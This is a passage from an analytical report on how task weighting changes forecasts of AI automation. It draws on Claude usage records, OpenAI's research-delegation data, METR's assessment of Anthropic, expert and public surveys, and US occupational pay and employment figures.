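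A job's "effective AI coverage" is calculated by multiplying each task's share of working time by Claude's success rate and adding up the results. Claude's records contain only two of the nine tasks listed for data entry workers, or 22%. But one of the two, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of the job, and Claude usually succeeds at it. If it took 70% of the day and Claude succeeded 80% of the time (both figures are invented), that task alone would give the job a coverage of 56%. Radiologists also score higher on this measure than on a simple count of tasks, because Claude does well at their two largest tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. Microbiologists score lower, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory research that takes most of their time.

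In most jobs where nearly every task appears in the records, effective coverage is lower than the share of tasks that appear. A forecaster who counted tasks would therefore tend to predict the automation of these jobs too early.

The success rates also have weaknesses. Claude judges from the transcript whether it succeeded, and Anthropic checked these judgements against a human researcher's on only a small set of conversations. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, its success rate will be higher than it would be on all the work in their jobs.

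Help from users also affects success rates. In the API records, which contain single exchanges, success is about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, 50% at 3.5 hours, and about 45% at five hours or more. On Claude.ai, where people can correct mistakes and break a task into steps, success falls more slowly, and Appel and colleagues extrapolate that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. The chat records are a good guide to what people and Claude can do together, but a forecast based on them would predict unaided automation too early.

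### How reweighting changes the productivity estimate

Tamkin and McCrory used records of conversations with Claude to estimate how much AI could raise productivity. For each conversation, Claude estimates how long the work would take a person alone and how long it takes with AI. A task's gain is the logarithm of the first time divided by the second. Tamkin and McCrory then use Hulten's theorem to add up the gains, weighting each task by its share of wages. The average request on Claude.ai would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with Claude, a 12-fold speed-up. If a task with that speed-up received 1% of all wages, it would raise productivity by 1% × ln 12, or about 2.5%.

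According to a projection published in 2025, widespread use of the AI of that time would raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. The projection assumes that the speed-ups spread through the economy, and does not measure what Claude had already added. Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with larger samples and then changed its assumptions.

| Calculation | Claude.ai records, points a year | API records, points a year |
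|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Time savings multiplied by success rates | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks within a job are complements (*e* = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Complements and success rates together | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks within a job are substitutes (*e* = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Allowing for failures removes a third of the gain in the chat records and almost half in the API records. Allowing for complements removes even more, since a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. The API results are more sensitive to the elasticity, *e*, because businesses use Claude for fewer kinds of task.

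How rare tasks are treated affects the estimate more than either adjustment does. Appel and colleagues left out any task with fewer than 200 conversations in a million. When they included tasks with as few as 15, the estimated gain on Claude.ai rose from 1.8 points a year to roughly 5. They chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduces the earlier result, so the agreement between the two estimates of 1.8 is not independent confirmation. The cut-off gives most tasks in the records a weight of zero, and there is no obvious way to decide how many conversations are enough to show that a task can be sped up throughout the economy.

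If a forecast's threshold were a 10% rise in productivity from AI, AI would reach it in about five years at 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly ten years at 1.0, and two years at 5. At 0.6 points a year, reaching it would take longer than the decade the estimate covers.

### Counting firms or their employees

Government surveys avoid the dependence on one company's customers. In late 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI according to Census Bureau data, but firms that used it employed 32% of workers. The gap arises because large firms are more likely to use AI:

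**share by employment = share of firms × (average size of firms that use AI ÷ average size of all firms)**

The two figures imply that firms using AI had about 1.8 times as many employees as the average firm, and 2.1 times as many as firms that didn't use it. If both shares rose by 5 points a year, firms using AI would employ half of the workforce after 3.6 years and make up half of all firms after 6.4.

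Both figures measure how widely employers have adopted AI, not how much of their work is done with it. A company's thousand employees all count toward the 32% even if only its marketing team uses AI. If firms that have adopted AI used it for a tenth of their work, that would be about 3% of all work. The survey could also miss employees who use a chatbot without telling their managers.

Conversation records have a similar gap, because they end when the user closes the session. In April, Anthropic (2026) began surveying Claude users about how they think AI is changing the rest of their work.

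### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI laboratories can track their own staff's use of AI much more closely. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that its agents completed unaided 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

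Success rates vary much more between kinds of task than between these two task lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If work consisted only of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would be 68% with monitoring as four-fifths of the work and 36% with monitoring as one-fifth. Success rates rose 23 points in the seven months between March and October, and at that pace the 32-point difference amounts to about ten months of progress.

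By contrast, weighting tasks by time hardly changes the average success rate here. Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of three-hour and six-hour tasks, and that AI completes 46% of the three-hour tasks and 35% of the six-hour tasks. The average success rate is 40.5% if every task counts equally and 38.7% if each task is weighted by its length.

A change in the mix of tasks can also look like progress. If researchers had started by delegating only serving code and then moved to a mix with 39% monitoring, the total would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix did change. Its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), lists monitoring among the uses that grew notably between January and August. Some of the reported doubling may therefore come from the change in mix, but probably not most of it, since researchers were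 also delegating more complex work and success rose in both length bands. Recalculating October's result with March's mix of tasks would separate the two effects, as base-year weights do for the economy.

The 35% success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks in October is a strict measure because it counts only tasks that agents completed unaided. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of this length over the previous six months. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at more than 70% of such tasks with or without help. Giving half credit for the assisted successes, as Massenkoff and McCrory do for assistive use, would make the rate 53% or more. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge success, and in the September analysis it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out could bias the rate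 if failures are harder to recognise than successes.

Averages over all tasks or all tokens (the units of text that a model processes) also give heavy users more influence. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A token count would give the heavier user's work almost 12 times the weight of the median researcher's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports spending of up to $23,000 a day, so the gap in dollars may have grown since then.

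### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An alternative to adding up tasks is to measure how fast a laboratory's models improve and estimate how much of that speed comes from AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

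METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built from many tests. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

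METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which can be used to estimate roughly how much research work AI has taken over. As in Davidson's model, automating a fraction *f* of the work lets people do 1/(1 − *f*) times as much of it. If progress is now twice as fast, 80% of the increase is a speed-up of 1.8, which corresponds to automating 44% of the work. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, AI's part is a speed-up of 1.32, which corresponds to 24%. The true share would be higher if a shortage of computing power holds back progress, because the same speed-up would then require more additional research work. It would be lower if AI mostly helps people with tasks instead of taking them over.

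Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated reason was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

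In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had not concluded this in its August report, so the two groups assessed the milestone differently despite having access to much of the same evidence.

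### The research that people keep

Delegated tasks are unlikely to represent all research work, because researchers choose what to delegate. If they delegate the tasks that suit AI best, a success rate of 46% overstates what agents could do with the rest. The rate also doesn't measure how much of their work researchers delegate. If delegated tasks made up half of all research hours, completing 46% of them would amount to 23% of the work. If they made up a fifth, it would be about 9%.

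The success rate can fall while the share of work done by AI rises. Suppose researchers delegate 40% of their work at first and agents complete 60% of it, so AI does 24% of the total. As the agents improve, researchers delegate 80%, including much harder tasks, and the agents complete 46%. The success rate has fallen by 14 percentage points, but AI now does 37% of the work.

Agents may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation, and researchers were running more experiments than before. Some of those experiments would probably never have been worth a researcher's time. They count as completed tasks but don't replace any work that people did a year earlier. The evidence of replacement is better in technical support, where attendance fell at several teams' sessions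 for helping researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which covers deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis and communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

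Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less concerned about bottlenecks. He reads METR's assessment as showing no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. The doubling that METR measured is strong evidence against the view that AI has barely affected research. But METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, which do not include choosing a research direction.

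The more weight planning has, the sooner it would limit research. If planning takes 10% of researchers' time and AI does everything else, the same people can do at most ten times as much research. If it takes 30%, the limit is about 3.3 times. Weighting activities by the tokens that agents produce would give planning a weight near zero and suggest almost no limit.

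## Surveys that ask when AI will do tasks or jobs

Tests and records of use describe today's AI, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from them to get a date. Surveys ask people for the date directly. Respondents rarely see task weights, but the wording of the milestone implies certain weights.

| Wording of the milestone | Implied weights | What decides the date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | Any weights above zero | The hardest task |
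| Machines can do every occupation | Any weights above zero | The hardest part of the hardest job |
| Machines can do half of all working hours | Time | The tasks that fill the most hours |
| Machines can do most economically valuable work | Pay or spending, usually unstated | The tasks that cost the most |
| The economy grows by 10% a year | Spending, which shifts as costs fall | The tasks that still limit output |

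McKinsey's dates for half of all working time use the wording in the third row. Surveys of experts more often use "every", which is harder to satisfy. Suppose AI has an even chance of being able to do each of ten tasks by 2047. If the chances are independent, the chance that it can do all ten is 1 in 1,024. Real tasks aren't independent, because the same advances help with many of them, so the true chance would be higher.

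### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of this kind. In October 2023 it contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that had two versions of the question about human-level AI. In one version, 1,714 researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, 774 researchers estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

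Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These gaps are odd, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain the gaps. Task weights can't explain them either.

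Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the 2023 gap, so *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) goes beyond the evidence in attributing it to "definitional choice alone". Grace and colleagues point out that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters, but this would add 69 years only if they thought a lasting disruption quite likely.

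The occupation group also spent more time on hard cases. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures typical tasks.

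In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two possible misreadings. One is that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated give this idea only limited support. The largest groups of answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91) and science (77), followed by healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, sports and media (39).

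Respondents may also have misread the occupation question as being about adoption. Sarma and colleagues treat economic deployment as part of that milestone, but the survey instructions excluded it, so this explanation works only if many respondents overlooked the instructions. The most likely main cause seems to be that respondents thought through hard cases, though the survey results don't distinguish this from the other possible causes.

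The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, a difference of ten years instead of 69. The two versions therefore differ mostly in how long automation might take if progress is slow. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, too, the last few tasks add decades only when automation is gradual.

The date of 2116 is also uncertain because it depends partly on the shape of the curves that the researchers fitted. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and 2116 was 93 years ahead.

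Changing the format of a question can move the answer by many years, even when the milestone and its weights stay the same. For the question about tasks, people who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities reached it after 17. This difference is larger than nearly every effect of reweighting in the studies of tasks.

### Guessing which task will be last

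The same survey included 39 specific tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of managing 33 of the tasks within ten years. They expected the other six to take longer:

| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
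| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026, about 24 years earlier than the survey's last forecast. Forecasts made only a year before the proof were also too cautious. The median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of these problems by 2040.

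A mistake like this matters more for "every task" than for a weighted share. If tasks are weighted by hours or pay, research mathematics gets almost no weight, and an error of 24 years barely changes the total. For "every task", respondents have to guess which task AI will be able to do last. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a house ten years before it could solve a Millennium Prize problem. If physical work is in fact automated last, they based their date on the wrong task, and it could be too early or too late.

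Answers to the broad questions are also less stable. Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast date for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved one year earlier. The date by which AI could do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime, but it's hard to see why this should move the date for all occupations by 48 years and the date for a typical task by only one.

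AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts. Its forecasts are now three years old, so smaller and more frequent surveys are a better guide to current opinion.

### Every office job, if it happens this century

The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public.

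In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave the panel's median dates for AGI as 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and sets a threshold of at least 90% of economically useful tasks. Physical occupations therefore have no weight, and the office job hardest for AI can decide the date.

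These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Panellists first gave the probability that it would, then the year they expected it if it did. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only after 2050.

The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than forecasting AI's abilities directly. If experts take a few years to accept that a system qualifies, that date will be later than the date when AI can do the work.

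On a question weighted by time, the panel's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, Aigazine reported. If that share kept rising by almost three percentage points a year, it would reach half of all hours in the early 2040s, several years before the experts' date for AGI. Assisting with half of working hours is a much lower bar than outperforming top professionals in every occupation. But people also have to adopt AI before it can assist them, which delays the hours milestone.

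Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, defines its AI milestones by short lists of tests. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. To count as "general AI", a system has to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with sceptical judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. According to *Futures of Intelligence*, the community forecast in February 2026 was that the weaker version would arrive in February 2028 and the stronger one in July 2033.

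Neither list weights its tests by economic importance, and AI has to pass every test on a list. So a robot that can't finish the model car could delay "general AI" even if AI could already do nearly all office work. AI could also pass all the tests without being able to do most jobs. The gap of five and a half years between the two dates reflects both harder tests and the addition of physical work, so it doesn't measure the effect of either alone.

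### From human-level AI to economic growth

A growth threshold weights tasks by spending. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a comparison between a growth threshold and a capability milestone. The study surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

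Respondents forecast US growth overall, and then under each of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can replace any freelance software engineer, paralegal or clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but the AI doesn't have to be in use.

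The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, averaged over five years. "AI experts" are the company staff and policy researchers together.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
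| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Under the rapid scenario, AI passes a "most tasks" milestone by 2030, but the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s. By then, only the AI experts' median has reached 5%, the growth rate at which Davidson's transition to transformative AI begins. Changing the milestone from tasks to growth therefore makes the date more than 15 years later for most of these groups.

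Because each person answered both questions, differences between respondents can't explain this delay. Task weights may be part of the cause, since a few tasks that AI can't do could hold back output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. But the economists also mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and shortages of infrastructure, so we can't attribute the delay to weights alone.

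Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation in respondents' long-run forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Even if everyone agreed on when AI could do most tasks, most of the disagreement about growth would remain.

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. Respondents were estimating which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match across research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. That is not quite the same as estimating whether AI will gain the listed abilities. The survey gives no weights for these areas, so someone who expects superhuman software engineers but clumsy robots has to decide how much robotics counts.

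### Turning eight tasks into a share of work

Korinek and colleagues took the opposite approach and calculated growth from people's answers about tasks. Between 11 and 23 August 2026, they surveyed 10,980 US adults about when AI would do eight cognitive tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | AI can already do it | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
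| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

To use these answers in their growth model, Korinek and colleagues convert the number of tasks that a person expects AI to do by 2030 into a share of all work:

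**share of work AI can do = (number of tasks ÷ 8) × 95% × 62%**

The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks, or 75%. If AI can do all eight, it can do 95% of knowledge work, and 62% of workers have knowledge jobs. This gives 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.62, or 44% of all work.

Under this count weighting, each task adds 7.4 percentage points, so a Nobel-level discovery counts for as much of the economy as all routine emails and documents. If the two tasks that the median respondent leaves out take up almost no working time, weighting by time would raise the 44% to nearly 59%. But eight tasks can't cover everything that office workers do. If the list misses a third of knowledge work, and AI can't do any of that third, the 44% would fall to 29%.

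Korinek and colleagues start from 14% in mid-2026, so reaching 44% by the start of 2030 means a rise of about 8.6 points a year. At that pace, the count would take another 21 months to reach the higher figure of 59%.

Respondents also estimated how widely people will use AI. The median estimates were that people will use AI for 40% of the work it can do, and that it will work alone in 47% of those cases. Multiplying the medians gives about 18% of all work done with AI and 8% automated. The 18% matches the expert panel's forecast for working hours, but the surveys measure AI use differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

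#### The same people's own jobs

The survey also asked respondents about their own work, and this question comes closer to measuring time. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 5% of US workers think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic staff, who answered mostly the same questions. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the average answers as 28% of working time for US workers and 75% for Anthropic staff.

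US adults' answers about eight tasks imply that AI could do 44% of all work by 2030, but workers' answers about their own time put the share at 28% on average. If the share of time also starts at 14% in mid-2026, it rises by 4 points a year and reaches 44% about four years after the estimate based on the eight tasks does. This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of weights, because both sets of answers come from the same survey in the same month.

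The 44% and 28% are hard to compare because the first is a median for all adults and the second is an average for those with jobs. People may also think their own work is harder to automate than other people's because they know its difficulties, which would lower the 28% regardless of the weights.

Asking people about tasks also produces much higher growth forecasts than asking them about growth directly. Combined in Korinek and colleagues' model, the median US adult's answers about tasks imply growth of 5.4% in 2030. Karger and colleagues' sample of the public forecast 2.4% when asked directly. Some of the difference arises because the model's figure is for a single year and the direct forecast is a five-year average. The rest could come from the model, from the different respondents, or from people not working out what their beliefs about tasks imply for the economy.

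The same calculation gives 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. The largest part of the gap between them and US adults comes from beliefs about how much time AI saves, not from the number of tasks it can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Weighting the eight tasks better would therefore leave much of this gap.

### Comparing dates from different surveys

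Forecasts for human-level AI now range over almost a century, and it is tempting to explain the range by the milestones.

| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace a company's AI researchers | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| "General AI" | Metaculus users, February 2026 | 2033 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, June 2026 | 2047 |
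| Every mainly non-physical occupation | Panel of experts, June 2026 | 2050 |
| Every task | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |

The earliest date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI systems, which gives all the weight to AI research. The 23-year gap between this date and the expert panel's doesn't measure the effect of that weighting, because Lifland and colleagues are a small group with unusually early forecasts, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and had read METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out five months after the panel's results.

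New evidence can move a forecast as much as a change in weights. In August 2026 one member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an even chance of reaching the milestone before 2029. By November, although the milestone and its weights hadn't changed, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

Similar dates can be misleading too. AI researchers in 2023 and superforecasters in 2026 both gave 2047, but only the researchers' milestone includes physical work. The superforecasters would presumably have given a later date for that milestone.

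The groups' forecasts have also differed in accuracy. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that reach to 2050, and 80,000 Hours, which reviewed five kinds of forecaster in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, considered none of them especially reliable. Still, part of the gap between superforecasters and AI companies probably comes from how fast they expect AI to progress, not from what they count.

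To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers would have to change only the weights in the question. They could ask one group when AI will be able to do the tasks that fill half of today's working hours, and ask another group about the tasks that receive half of today's pay. None of these surveys did this, and the effect would be hard to detect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 years and the true difference is two years, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The total of about 3,140 is more than the number who responded to the AI Impacts survey in 2023. Asking each person both questions would probably require far fewer people, because a person's general optimism about AI affects both answers and cancels out in the difference.

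## Which weighting fits which risk

People who forecast AI usually have some consequence in mind, and different consequences depend on different quantities. Someone worried about mass unemployment needs to know how many people do the work that AI takes over, while someone worried about a biological attack needs to know about a few skills that make up almost none of the economy. The table shows how much these quantities can differ, using May 2025 employment and mean pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers 155.5 million US jobs with a mean wage of $69,770.

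| Occupation | Share of jobs | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and counter workers | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Software developers | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Data scientists | 0.17% | 0.31% |
| Information security analysts | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Microbiologists | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The pay column assumes that everyone works full-time, so it probably overstates the share that goes to fast-food workers.

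### Jobs, labour income and growth

Automating all fast-food and counter work would put more than twice as many people out of work as automating all software development, but the total pay lost would be only half as much. A forecast of job loss should therefore weight tasks by the number of people who do them, or by hours if employers are likely to shorten the working week rather than lay people off.

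Even with those weights, exposure alone doesn't predict job loss. Korinek and colleagues note that AI has had fairly little effect on the overall labour market so far, although people use it much more than before. The effects may stay small or may only be starting.

The link is weak partly because customers buy more of a service when AI makes it cheaper. Suppose AI halves the time a person needs for a task. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, employers then need about 29% less labour for that task, not 50%, if wages and total output stay the same. Job loss also depends on how often AI replaces people instead of assisting them, and on how many new tasks appear. Their three scenarios for 2030 show how much these two factors matter. The third and fourth rows of the table follow arithmetically from their assumptions.

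| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Fall in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 21.5% |
| Automated share of pay, minus new tasks | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Labour's share of income, estimated from the row above | 59.4% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Labour's share of income in the full model | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

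AI does about eight times as much cognitive work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but employment falls 43 times as much. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces people in 90% of its uses and creates no new tasks for them. In the modest scenario, it replaces people in half of its uses, and they gain one new task for every two they lose.

A national total also does not show who loses work. Unemployed sales and office workers who find a job leave the cognitive occupations 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. Automating an hour of management may therefore cause longer unemployment than automating an hour of clerical work, although both count equally in the total.

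Pay is the right weight for labour's share of national income. When a machine takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital, however little the employer saves. Labour's share, which is 60% before automation, should therefore fall by roughly the fraction of pay that went to the automated tasks, minus the fraction that goes to new tasks. The last two rows of the table show that this rule comes close to the full model, even in the extreme scenario. This doesn't test the model against real data, but it suggests that a forecaster can estimate the fall without most of the model's equations.

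Wage shares don't predict how much workers earn in total, though. In the extreme scenario, workers receive a smaller share of a much larger economy, and total labour income is 0.5% higher than without AI. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower, but gains in other occupations slightly exceed that loss.

Growth depends on which tasks AI automates and how much it cuts their cost. Suppose two automated tasks each account for 1% of all pay, and AI cuts the cost of one by 10% and the other by 90%. Automating either task lowers labour's share of income by about the same amount, but automating the second adds roughly nine times as much to output. Spending shares are the right weights for adding up small savings, but when savings are large, output depends more on the weak links that remain.

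### Why AI research needs a separate forecast

Weighting by pay gives AI research almost no influence on the total. The closest official category, computer and information research scientists, receives 0.05% of US pay. Many AI researchers have other job titles, but adding every software developer and data scientist raises the share to 2.7%, which is far too high. If one in twenty of those developers and data scientists works on AI research, the share is about 0.2%.

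If AI took over all of this work, a milestone weighted by pay would be 0.2 percentage points closer. It would arrive about two weeks sooner if the share of work AI can do rises by 5 points a year. But automated research could also change that rate. A milestone 30 points away would take six years at 5 points a year. If automated research doubled the rate after the first year, the milestone would arrive after three and a half years.

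AI research therefore belongs in the forecast of how fast AI improves rather than in the share of work AI can do. If a forecaster gave AI research 30% of the total weight because of its importance, automating it would raise the share by 30 percentage points even if almost nobody's job had changed. Forecasting AI research separately from the rest of the economy avoids this problem.

In Davidson's best-guess run, help from AI more than halves the time between 20% and 100% automation. He also guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks, would follow AGI within a year. His main reason is that AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold.

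Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a similar case for science as a whole in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He describes AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology, which he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA could be one system or a collection of specialised ones, so it could be narrower than AGI. New ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Computers don't set off this loop today because people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. In *Are we trending toward transformative AI*, Karnofsky put the chance of something like PASTA at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

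PASTA is a 100% milestone for a shorter list of tasks, those that science needs, so its date depends on the task that is hardest to automate. If that task is running laboratory experiments, PASTA could come much later than AI that can read papers, form hypotheses and analyse data.

#### Research or broad automation?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against giving research tasks the most weight in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that research and development (R&D) accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while investment in more capital accounts for about half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They accept that AI used only for research could add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they expect AI that does ordinary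 jobs to add more.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research first. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of the 14 tasks (43%) that O\*NET lists for medical scientists. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers this share only to 40%. The other tasks need skills such as handling samples, using equipment or managing long projects. They expect AI to have automated many routine jobs by the time it can do all of that.

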